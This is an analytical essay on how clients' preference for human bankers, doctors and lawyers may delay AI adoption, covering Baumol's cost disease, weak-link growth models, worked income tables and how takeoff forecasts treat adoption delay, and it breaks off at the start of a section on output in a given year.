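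Late in 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share of firms reporting use rose to about 17%. Most of that rise probably came from the change in wording, so many firms seem to use AI for marketing, correspondence or accounts without counting it as part of the service they sell.

Doctors and in-house lawyers report rates of AI use well above the 38% of employed adults in Pew's survey who used chatbots for tasks at work. The surveys asked different questions, but the gap is too wide for wording to explain all of it. Clients are supposed to value the relationship most in these professions, and they still deal with the doctor or lawyer.

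*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) examined how people and firms used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. When firms connected their own software to Claude, 77% of the use was automation, in which the AI completes a task with little back-and-forth, compared with about half on the chat website. Much of the firms' use was coding and office administration, which clients never see, so the 77% does not measure how many customers now deal with an AI.

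Tasks in business and financial operations fell from 6% of conversations on the chat website around the start of 2025 to 3% that August, while education rose from 9% to 12%. Finance may have been lagging, or its use may have grown, but more slowly than the very fast-growing total. Financial firms may also have moved their work from the website to their own software.

Firms seemed to care more about what the AI could do than about its price, since the tasks they used it for most tended to cost more. For these firms, better AI should speed up adoption more than cheaper AI would. Appel and colleagues also found signs that firms struggled to supply the information the model needed for complex work, which may force them to reorganise their data. In a bank or a law firm, some of that information is the adviser's knowledge of the client. If nobody has written it down, the AI will give generic advice,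 and a client who rejects that advice may appear to be insisting on a human adviser.

None of these figures measures how often an AI deals with a client from start to finish, so any estimate of the gap between office and client-facing use is rough. For routine work in finance and law, the best guess is that client-facing use will trail office use by about four years, and that clients' preference for people will account for about one year of that gap, with a range of zero to four. The one-year estimate is low because the experiments with real stakes found little or no premium for a human provider. It could be too low for clients with a long-standing adviser, because none of those experiments asked anyone to give up a person they already knew.

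## What slow sectors do to economic growth

Clients who insist on a person slow economic growth only by making people do hours of work that machines could do. In a hybrid service, these are the hours a professional spends with the client, since software can do the paperwork without the client noticing. The effect on growth depends on the share of the work those hours make up and on how readily people would buy something else instead.

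### How many hours clients protect

Doctors' hours are the best documented. Sinsky, Colligan and colleagues (2016), in *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice*, observed 57 American physicians for 430 hours. Briones reports in *How much time do ambulatory-care physicians spend on electronic health records (EHRs)?* that the physicians spent 27% of office hours face to face with patients and 49.2% on electronic records and desk work. Even in the exam room, records and desk work took 37% of their time. Diaries showed another one to two hours of record-keeping after work, so face-to-face time with patients took less than a quarter of a nine- or ten-hour day.

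Studies that count whole appointments give a higher figure. *Road to Better Work-Life Balance?* found that 317 primary care physicians spent 6 hours 48 minutes of a nine-hour day on office visits, including time spent typing while the patient waited. *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* found that records took 35% of the average in-person visit at clinics for American veterans. Subtracting that share from the 6 hours 48 minutes leaves about four and a half hours, or half the day. Time spent on records also varies widely by specialty. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* found that for every eight hours of appointments, infectious disease doctors spent 8.4 hours in the records system and orthopaedic doctors spent 3.3.

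Lawyers seem to spend even less time with clients. Remus and Levy's *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* analysed how large law firms divide their time. Advising clients took 9.3% of invoiced hours at firms with more than 1,000 lawyers and 3.2% at smaller ones, compared with more than a quarter for legal analysis and strategy, according to Legal IT Insider's *How much of what lawyers do can be automated*. Roughly another quarter went on tasks that include other communications, and counting all of it as client contact would bring the total to about 35% at the largest firms and 28% at the others. Legal IT Insider's *Can Robots be Lawyers?* notes that the invoices leave out sole practitioners, who probably deal with clients more.

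There are few comparable observations of financial advisers and sales representatives. A reasonable guess is that both spend between a quarter and a half of their working time with clients, because preparation, paperwork and travel take up much of the rest.

These shares leave a lot of room for growth even if no client gives up seeing a person. If software did everything else, a doctor who now spends 27% of the day with patients could see 3.7 times as many without shortening visits. One who spends half the day with patients could see twice as many. After that one-time gain, output per doctor can rise only if visits get shorter or more effective, or if some patients stop asking for a doctor.

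### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when the composer wrote it. Factory workers produce more every decade and earn more as a result. Musicians' pay has to rise too, or they will leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this rise in relative cost Baumol's cost disease.

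The same would happen to a loan officer's time. If machines let a bakery make ten times as many loaves per worker, and wages rise to match, an hour of the loan officer's time will cost ten times as many loaves as before. The effect on spending depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one good with another when relative prices change. The expensive service's share of spending falls if the elasticity is above 1, because buyers cut back on it sharply, and rises if it is below 1, because they cut back less.

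The sector with the fastest progress can therefore shrink as a share of the economy. Imas gives farming as the standard example. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, although Americans eat more. Food became cheap and people could eat only so much, so they spent more of their money on other things.

### A worked example

Suppose labour is the only input and everyone earns the same wage. Human-provided services take 20% of spending at the start, so they have a weight of 0.2. The elasticity of substitution between these services and everything else is 0.5. Machines then make workers in the rest of the economy A times as productive, while an hour of human service stays an hour. Average real income, compared with the start, is:

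real income = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 × A^−0.5)²

The last column of the table shows how fast income grows if productivity rises tenfold every 20 years, or about 12% a year.

| Productivity in the rest of the economy | Real income | Automated sector's share of spending | Income growth over the previous 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1 | 80% | |
| 10 times | 4.9 times | 56% | 8.2% a year |
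| 100 times | 12.8 times | 29% | 4.9% a year |
| 1,000 times | 19.7 times | 11% | 2.2% a year |
| 10,000 times | 23.1 times | 4% | 0.8% a year |
| No limit | 25 times | 0% | |

Income growth at any moment equals productivity growth in the automated sector multiplied by that sector's share of spending. Because the share keeps falling, growth slows long before income reaches its limit. At the halfway point, with income 12.8 times its starting level, growth has dropped by almost two thirds. Productivity in the automated sector is still growing as fast as before, but most spending is now outside it.

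The limit, 25 times the starting income, is very high. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and at that rate a 25-fold increase would take about 160 years. People in the example also get more human service, because its share of workers rises from 20% to 71% after the hundredfold gain, which gives clients 3.6 times as many hours. If workers couldn't change jobs, the limit would be 5 times the starting income. Retraining a software tester as a nurse takes years, so the real economy would probably lie between these two cases for some time.

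The result is very sensitive to how much of the economy clients reserve for people.

| Weight of human services | Real income after a tenfold gain elsewhere | After a hundredfold gain | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.8 times | 27.7 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 4.9 times | 12.8 times | 25 times |
| 0.4 | 2.9 times | 4.7 times | 6.25 times |

Halving the weight quadruples the limit, so the limit depends heavily on how much of the work clients want people to do. Suppose banking, medicine, law, sales and similar services make up 30% of spending. If clients insisted on people for the whole job, the weight would be 0.3 and income could rise to at most 11 times its current level. If they insisted on people only for the time spent with them, and that time was a third of the work, the weight would be 0.1 and the limit would be 100 times the current level.

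A fixed weight also implies a permanent ceiling on adoption. If clients are just slow to switch, the weight falls towards zero as they do.

The elasticity matters much more in the long run than at first. If it is 0.3 instead of 0.5, a tenfold gain still raises income 4.3 times, not much less than at 0.5, but the limit on the rise in income falls from 25 times to 10. If it is 1, the tenfold gain raises income 6.3 times and there is no limit. A forecast for the next ten or twenty years therefore needs a good estimate of how fast the machines improve, and the elasticity becomes the important estimate when forecasting where the economy ends up.

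Economists don't agree on that estimate. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It bases the figure on a study of three broad groups of occupations, and notes that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. It also applies 0.5 to two versions of the same task, so a contract reviewed by AI and one reviewed by a person are poor substitutes in its model. That looks too low for many services. Buyers in the computer game experiment paid no more for games when they knew a person had designed them, so they treated human-designed and AI-designed games as close substitutes. An elasticity of 0.5 fits the choice between legal advice and groceries better than the choice between a human lawyer and an AI lawyer.

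### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the slow tasks "weak links". A complicated process can go only as fast as its weakest part allows. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces this idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 model, named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American incomes have kept growing at about 2% a year.

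Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, GDP is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP. An infinite supply of it would raise GDP by 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They estimate that all the cognitive work a person could do remotely on a computer makes up a third of GDP. Automating all of it would raise GDP by about 18% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if σ is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its current level if σ is 0.75. These gains leave out what displaced workers would produce in other jobs, which raised the gain in the worked example from 5 times to 25 times.

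Conversable Economist reports a similar figure from Jones's article in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, where replacing all cognitive labour raises GDP by 19%. In that article, cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs instead of a third. The formula gives 19% for a share of one half if σ is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes to Jones's newer work. Jones seems to have assumed that AI can do more of the economy's work but that the remaining tasks hold output back more, and the two changes almost cancel out.

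The historical evidence for weak links comes from Jones and Tonetti, who estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, the American private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. They dated each task's automation by asking ChatGPT when machines had taken it over, a step they call heroic. The estimated loss stayed above half of growth for every elasticity they tried. Growth has come mostly from machines taking over new kinds of work, and client-facing work is one of the largest areas left to automate.

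#### Simulations of future growth

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation spreads and machines also help produce the ideas that improve them. In one scenario, AI continues historical patterns, and machines' productivity rises 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. In the other, every machine improves as quickly as computers have, and machines' productivity rises 9.5 points a year faster than people's. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

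Jones updated these numbers in a talk in May 2026. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), growth in the first scenario rises to 3.0% at the last point marked on the chart, compared with 2.9% in the March version. The second scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", changed more, with growth reaching 13.0%, a point Bayesian Investor dates to 2040.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly extra output feeds back into research and then into more output. Jones and Tonetti measure this feedback with a single number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. In the first scenario, Φ is 0.95 and population grows by 1% a year, so growth would settle at 19% a year, though it would take a very long time to get close to that rate. In the second scenario, Φ is about 2, so growth keeps accelerating and incomes become infinite before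 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Clients matter to that condition because a client who will never accept a machine creates a task that machines never take over, even if they could do it well. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and "negotiating a delicate business deal". They simulated one case in which people always keep 3% of tasks and another in which machines eventually do everything. In the historical scenario, the income paths for the two cases are indistinguishable for 75 years. In the fast scenario, they separate completely by the 2050s.

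Unless AI improves very fast, it hardly matters for forecasts up to the end of this century whether clients' resistance only delays AI adoption or permanently limits it. If AI does improve that fast, growth keeps accelerating under a delay, but under a permanent limit it eventually falls back towards the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

#### Whether client-facing work is really a weak link

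Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists and AI developers disagree about growth largely because economists take weak links more seriously. But some economists doubt that weak links must keep growth slow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones's results with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

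Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. On this view, robots will match a typical worker by about the end of the decade, and the remaining limits will be things like energy. Some human tasks may survive, such as caring for people with dementia or playing sport, but industry will be able to expand without them. Jones agrees that growth can speed up once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. They disagree mostly about when that will happen, and a robot that could rewire an old house by 2030 would resolve much of the disagreement.

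The argument about what industry needs applies to client-facing work even if robots arrive late. Growth models usually have a single kind of output, which people can either consume or turn into new machines, so a shortage of human labour slows both. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell suggests modelling the two separately. Machines might then build more machines without human help, while a preference for human service, such as a patient's wish to see a doctor, would limit only what people consume.

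Industry buys loans, legal work and supplies, so it would slow down if business buyers insisted on dealing with people. But large companies are pressing their lawyers to use AI, and most business buyers tell Gartner they would rather order without a sales representative. Clients' preferences could therefore slow the growth of consumption while industrial output takes off. GDP growth would then depend on how much of its income the economy invests.

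### Whether richer people buy more human service

In the worked example, people spend a growing share of their money on human services only because those services become relatively expensive. Imas thinks rising income has a larger effect, because people want different things as they get richer. Imas cites a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri on structural change, the long movement of spending and jobs from farming to manufacturing and then to services. They attributed over 75% of it to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices.

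In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall. The gap was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education, where Imas sees a strong human element. If AI makes most people richer, Imas expects spending across the economy to shift toward these kinds of services.

A tilt like that would slow growth sooner than the worked example suggests. If the weight of human services rose from 0.2 to 0.4 by the time productivity elsewhere had grown a hundredfold, the automated sector would receive 13% of spending instead of 29%, and income would grow less than half as fast. Imas welcomes the tilt because it would keep people in work, and claims that labour will remain a substantial part of the economy, but not that it will keep its current share of national income.

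Trammell accepts that human service might come to dominate spending, and that even a mild taste for it could be enough. Suppose satisfaction depends on machine-made goods K and human services L like this:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1. But the number of machines can grow without limit, while each person can work only so many hours. Eventually another doubling of machine-made goods adds almost no satisfaction, and people spend nearly all their income on human services.

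Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero, mainly because inventors keep finding new things for machines to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead they bought cars and smartphones. Competition from new drinks has likewise reduced original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today. Trammell also cites Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer Americans spend relatively more on labour-intensive products. Labour's share fell anyway, because new uses for machines outweighed this effect.

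A concert or a long talk with an adviser also takes time that a client could spend on something else, and machine-made alternatives keep getting better. In Trammell's example, someone who prefers driverless taxis would turn down even a free ride with a human driver, because the trip would still take time. Other scarce things, such as land and natural beaches, may also absorb the money that richer people have to spend.

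Trammell and Imas debated this in the comments under Imas's essay. Trammell wrote that the rich have bought more human-made goods than the poor since the Dark Ages, but that people are now hundreds of times richer and spend almost nothing on human performers. Imas replied that performers are the wrong measure, because the relational sector also includes education, care, hospitality and therapy. He added that today's rich, unlike medieval lords, could choose cheap automated substitutes but still buy human service. Trammell answered that this shows only what they buy before someone invents something better, but conceded that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, the sector may have grown and could keep growing.

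Much therefore depends on which jobs count as relational. Imas's broad definition covers work that employs nearly 50 million Americans, but most of them do things that machines have only recently become able to do, or still can't. Families that spend more on doctors as they get richer want better health, which they have had to buy from people. Their spending is weak evidence of what they would pay for a human doctor once a machine was as good. The experiments with real money found small premiums for human work or none, which supports Trammell's view for most professional services. Imas's case is stronger for restaurants, childcare and therapy, where clients may be paying in large part for the person.

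The dispute is about spending and labour's share of income, and neither side estimates how quickly clients will accept AI. A bank could automate all its routine work within five years while its customers spent the savings on restaurants and personal trainers. But the two arguments have opposite implications for the adoption ceiling. Fewer clients will ever switch to AI if they value a human provider more as they get richer, as Imas expects, but more will switch if their time becomes more valuable.

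The earlier client, who values a person at $120 and pays a fee of $100, would never choose even a free AI. If seeing the person takes an hour longer than using the AI, and that hour becomes worth $30 more because the client has better uses for it, the person is now worth only $90 to the client, who will switch once the AI costs less than $10. Time may matter less in investment advice, because the value of an hour a year with an adviser is small compared with the money at stake.

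## Where client-facing work enters takeoff forecasts

Clients can directly hold back a takeoff in economic growth, because a bank that wants an AI to advise its customers needs those customers to agree. Their effect on a takeoff in AI research is only indirect, since an AI laboratory can have an AI run its experiments if its own staff agree.

Forecasters disagree about whether AI will transform the economy mainly through superhuman researchers or through the automation of everyday work. Epoch AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett discussed this question in a podcast, and their dates for milestones such as sustained GDP growth above 5% a year differed by a factor of two or three. A forecaster who expects the change to start with researchers can mostly ignore clients until the research is done, but one who expects it to come from everyday work has to allow for them from the beginning.

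### Research without clients

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how much research the company's coding agents do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users.

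OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand to agents, so the rise may not reflect ability alone. The figures overstate progress if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, and understate it if they became more ambitious. The median researcher's daily use of agents also rose 62% from September to October, to $2,400 at list prices, though part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models.

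The median OpenAI researcher also said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the agents. This is a stated preference, like those in the surveys of patients, but it favors AI, whereas patients in Hong Kong said they would pay extra to see a human doctor.

People still do much of the work of AI development. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are still central to it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They tested AI agents on open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Weak technology therefore still holds back research, as it held back early cash machines and telephone switches, but the researchers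 who use the agents want more of them.

### How clients could still slow research

AI laboratories pay for much of their computing out of revenue, and some of that revenue depends on clients accepting AI. Suppose a laboratory spends all its revenue on computing and would earn a fifth of that revenue from AI that deals directly with the clients of banks, clinics, law firms and shops. If half of those clients insist on a person, the laboratory loses a tenth of its revenue and buys a tenth less computing. If its computing budget doubles every year, the budget reaches any given level about eight weeks late. The true loss would be smaller, because a doctor whose patients insist on seeing her may still pay for AI that writes her notes.

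Investors could turn that small loss into a large one, because they fund laboratories based on expected future earnings. If slow sales to banks and hospitals convinced them that AI would earn far less than they had hoped, they might withdraw much more than the missing revenue. A laboratory that had to halve its computing budget would fall a full year behind, on the same growth assumption. Clients' effect on research therefore depends more on what investors conclude from their behaviour than on the fees they withhold.

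Revenue can also mislead forecasters who use it to measure AI progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. They originally relied on measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, of how long a coding task AI can handle. In August they added two methods, one based on laboratories' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their engineers, and they prefer the latter. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to take over coding when revenue reaches eight times its present level. If revenue doubles every year, that takes three years. If reluctant clients stretch each doubling to 18 months, the forecast moves to four and a half years, even though AI's coding ability may be the same in both cases.

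Public support matters because governments can restrict research directly. In Pew's survey, far more American adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one. Clients' reluctance could push public opinion in either direction. People frustrated by a bank's chatbot may vote for politicians who want to restrain AI. But if clients insist on human bankers and lawyers, fewer people lose their jobs, and the pressure for restrictions may ease. In that case, slow adoption could help research continue with less interference.

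Conversations with clients also provide training data, and training on sales conversations seems to explain much of Javo's lead over a general model. If few clients talk to an AI adviser, its maker has less data to train it on. That would slow improvement much more in client-facing work than in AI research, where laboratories produce their own data by running experiments.

A takeoff in AI research would affect clients too, because faster progress should make AI cheaper and better sooner. That would shorten the adoption lag without necessarily lowering the ceiling.

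### How earlier models treat adoption

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Davidson's median was about three years. In the model, more computing and better algorithms let AI do more tasks, and AI then speeds up both the research and the economy that pays for it.

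Davidson counted a task as one that AI could do if organisations could profitably hand it over within a year of making this a priority. The definition allows at most a year for reorganisation and doesn't account for firms with other priorities. Clients could affect the count only through the word "profitably", since a bank can't profit from an AI adviser that its customers refuse to use. Davidson was trying to measure what AI could do, so the three years are best read as a forecast of capability. If the definition were applied literally, AI would never reach 100% as long as clients reserved some tasks for people.

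Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines models of how computing power improves AI, how AI takes over tasks, and how the economy grows when investment responds to the returns from AI. Users set the assumptions, so it produces scenarios rather than a single forecast. Its nearest equivalent to an adoption delay is an adjustment cost, which makes rapid increases in investment expensive. This fits data centre construction, which companies can speed up by spending more, but spending more won't necessarily make a cautious client trust an AI adviser. *GATE* has no separate term for clients' preferences. A user could approximate their effect by slowing the automation of all tasks, but that would also slow the automation of work that clients never see.

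Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered human preferences explicitly in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. The main argument for such growth is that adding machines to a fixed number of workers brings smaller and smaller gains, but if AI can do the workers' jobs, the economy can use its output to make more "workers" as well as more machines, and the gains no longer shrink. The argument doesn't hold for work where clients accept only human advisers, because the supply of advisers still depends on the population.

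Erdil and Besiroglu assessed nine objections, including the possibility that people will prefer human-provided goods and services, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace most human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They left open questions about regulation, physical bottlenecks, the value of superhuman abilities and the pace of automation. Client preference could still matter through the pace of automation, the closest thing in the review to an adoption lag. If client preference only delayed the handover of work to AI, the argument would still hold, but explosive growth would start later.

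The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far lower forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). About 20% of the work in the American economy consists of tasks that AI could affect. Firms would find it worthwhile to automate about 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying that saving by the 4.6% share gives a rise of about 0.66% over ten years in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

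Acemoglu assumes that firms will automate 23% of the tasks AI could affect. That figure comes from research on whether computer vision, software that interprets images, would be cheaper than the people who now do the work, so it reflects cost but not what clients would accept. If clients blocked half of that automation, his forecast productivity gain over a decade would fall from 0.66% to 0.33%, a difference too small to notice. Even if firms automated every task AI could affect, the gain would be only 2.9%. Client preference matters little in a forecast this low because there is so little growth to delay.

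Acemoglu's inputs are now out of date, because the cost savings came from experiments with early chatbots that could not complete a four-hour research task unaided. Other economists had already used larger inputs in the same kind of calculation. In 2024 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points. That median is about ten times Acemoglu's annual rate, because his figure of similar size covers a whole decade. OECD economists estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points a year, partly depending on the speed of adoption. At these rates, a few years' delay by clients would matter, although neither estimate separates clients' reluctance from other causes of delay.

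The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts about AI use as well as capability. In 2025 the median member of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The experts had to allow for every cause of delay, including clients, but their answers don't show how much they allowed for each. Clients who insist on a person would hardly reduce this number, because the time a financial adviser spends using AI to prepare for a meeting counts as assisted. The share of meetings in which the client talks only to an AI would be a better measure of client resistance.

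### Positions in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects the research takeoff very soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving AI at about twice the historical rate, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group calculates that using AI makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November.

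Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and a later date when they also require a match with the slower progress of May 2026. These methods rely on measures such as the quality of AI's research judgement and its share of a laboratory's work. None of them includes clients, which is reasonable for a forecast of research. Clients could upset the forecast mainly if their dislike of AI led to restrictive laws, causing the slowdown that the forecast rules out.

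Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. White-collar work includes advising borrowers and representing clients, but the forecast covers only AI's capability, not its adoption. For some clients, adoption could follow soon after. If AI cost a sixteenth of a lawyer's fee when it first became as good as a lawyer, clients who believed it was as good would have reason to switch immediately, unless they valued a human lawyer at more than the price difference or had an insurer or employer paying the bill. The law and other clients' doubts about the AI's quality would also cause delay.

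Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median as 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, argued against him. They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps making AI research more efficient while computing power and real-world data stay fixed, and each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil puts the chance of this within three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

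In the debate, Erdil explains the disagreement by doubts about whether software can improve itself that much without more computing and data. Those doubts concern research, so they don't make the 2040 date an allowance for slow adoption by clients. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Erdil why fully automating remote work alone would take another 30 years. The date has since moved about 15 years earlier, more likely because of the speed of AI progress than because of new evidence about clients.

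Kapoor and colleagues put the most weight on slow adoption. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They list regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political pushback as obstacles. They don't list clients' preference for dealing with people, though professional norms and political pushback may partly reflect it. Their examples, such as clinical trials and bans on AI legal advice, concern rules and institutions, which legislators and regulators can reform. A patient's wish to see a doctor is harder to change, so if such preferences caused most of the delay, Kapoor and colleagues' programme of improving institutions would speed adoption less than they hope.

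An earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), argues that in some fields AI use lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons. Autonomous eye screening also spread slowly, with few clinics offering it eight years after approval, but payment and equipment held it back more than safety did. Neither essay gives a date or a growth rate, so forecasters have to turn the argument into numbers themselves.

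| Forecast | What it forecasts | Prediction | What stands for adoption delay | Client preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Capability | About 3 years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Up to a year to reorganise | Only through "profitably" |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | Growth rate | Roughly tenfold acceleration is plausible | Pace of automation | Considered as an objection |
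| Acemoglu, 2024 | Productivity level | 0.66% gain over ten years | The 23% of exposed work that firms automate | None |
| *GATE* | Growth rate and output | Depends on the user's settings | Adjustment costs | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Use at work | 18% of US work hours in 2030 | Left to each expert | Not separated |
| Lifland and colleagues | Date of a research capability | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | None needed | None |
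| Erdil, 2026 | Date of full automation | Median of 2040 | Not stated | Not given as a reason |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Pace of social change | Slower than capability | Human and organisational change | Not listed |

Modellers could account for clients by splitting each job into the part clients see and the part they don't, with a separate adoption lag for each. For an American doctor, the visible part is between a quarter and a half of the working day. Acemoglu's calculation would then use two adoption rates instead of the single 23%. In Davidson's model and *GATE*, AI would take over paperwork at once and consultations years later, leaving less output early on to pay for more AI. The date of the superhuman researcher would hardly change unless investors stopped paying for computing because of clients' reluctance.

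## Whether the friction widens or narrows forecasts

Allowing for clients' reluctance to deal with machines can widen or narrow a forecast. Forecasts of dates usually widen, because it is hard to predict how many years clients will take to switch. Forecasts of how much AI adds to output in a given year usually narrow, at least in percentage points, because clients' reluctance reduces the largest gains most. For growth rates, the effect depends on how sure the forecaster is that adoption will be slow.

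### Dates

Suppose a forecaster's estimate of when AI will be able to do a financial adviser's whole job has a standard deviation of 3 years, and the estimate of how long clients will then take to accept it has a standard deviation of 4 years. If the two are unrelated, the date when AI serves most clients has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5 years. On a bell curve, the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles grows from about 8 years for AI's ability alone to about 13 years with the client delay included.

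If the two are related, with a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

standard deviation = √(3² + 4² + 2 × ρ × 3 × 4)

A correlation of 0.5 raises the standard deviation to about 6.1 years and the range to about 16.

Clients may well wait longer to switch if capable AI arrives later, because slow progress would also make its price fall more slowly. Suppose that a capable AI adviser starts at the same price as a human one. With fast progress it arrives in 2028 and its price halves every year, while with slow progress it arrives in 2036 and its price halves every three years. A client who would pay twice as much for a person switches in 2029 in the fast case and in 2039 in the slow one, so the friction widens the gap between the two cases from 8 years to 10.

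A public backlash would have the opposite effect. If fast progress cost many people their jobs and legislators responded by banning AI advisers for five years, the client in the fast case would switch in 2034, only 5 years before the client in the slow case. But the backlash would have to be strong and reliable to make the switching date easier to predict than the technology. If the standard deviation is 3 years for the technology's arrival and 4 years for the client's delay in switching, the correlation between the two would have to be below about −0.67.

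Project planners face the same problem when they add up uncertain tasks. In an example from GAO, a 90% correlation between related trades moved a house's median finishing date by one day, but its 80th percentile from 4 March to 9 March. GAO adds that task lengths move in opposite directions less often than they move together. A best guess for AI advisers is a correlation between 0 and 0.5, so allowing for clients should widen the forecast.

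How much client friction widens a forecast depends on how uncertain the technology's arrival date is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, if it comes this century. The experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. On a bell curve, that spread is a standard deviation of about 19 years, and adding the 4-year standard deviation for client delay barely changes it. For someone who expects such AI around 2028, with a standard deviation of one year, adding client delay raises the standard deviation to 4.1 years. Forecasters who expect such AI soon therefore have the most to gain from studying clients.

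A bell curve also treats early and late surprises as equally likely, but clients can't take less than zero years to switch and may take decades. PMI's *Origins of schedule overrun* lists reasons why project forecasts can look too symmetrical, including lopsided inputs, missing correlations and extreme events that the planner left out. Here, the extreme event is that more than half of clients never switch. If that has a 15% chance, the 90th percentile of the date by which half have switched is "never", and a standard deviation can't describe the forecast.

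### Output in a given year

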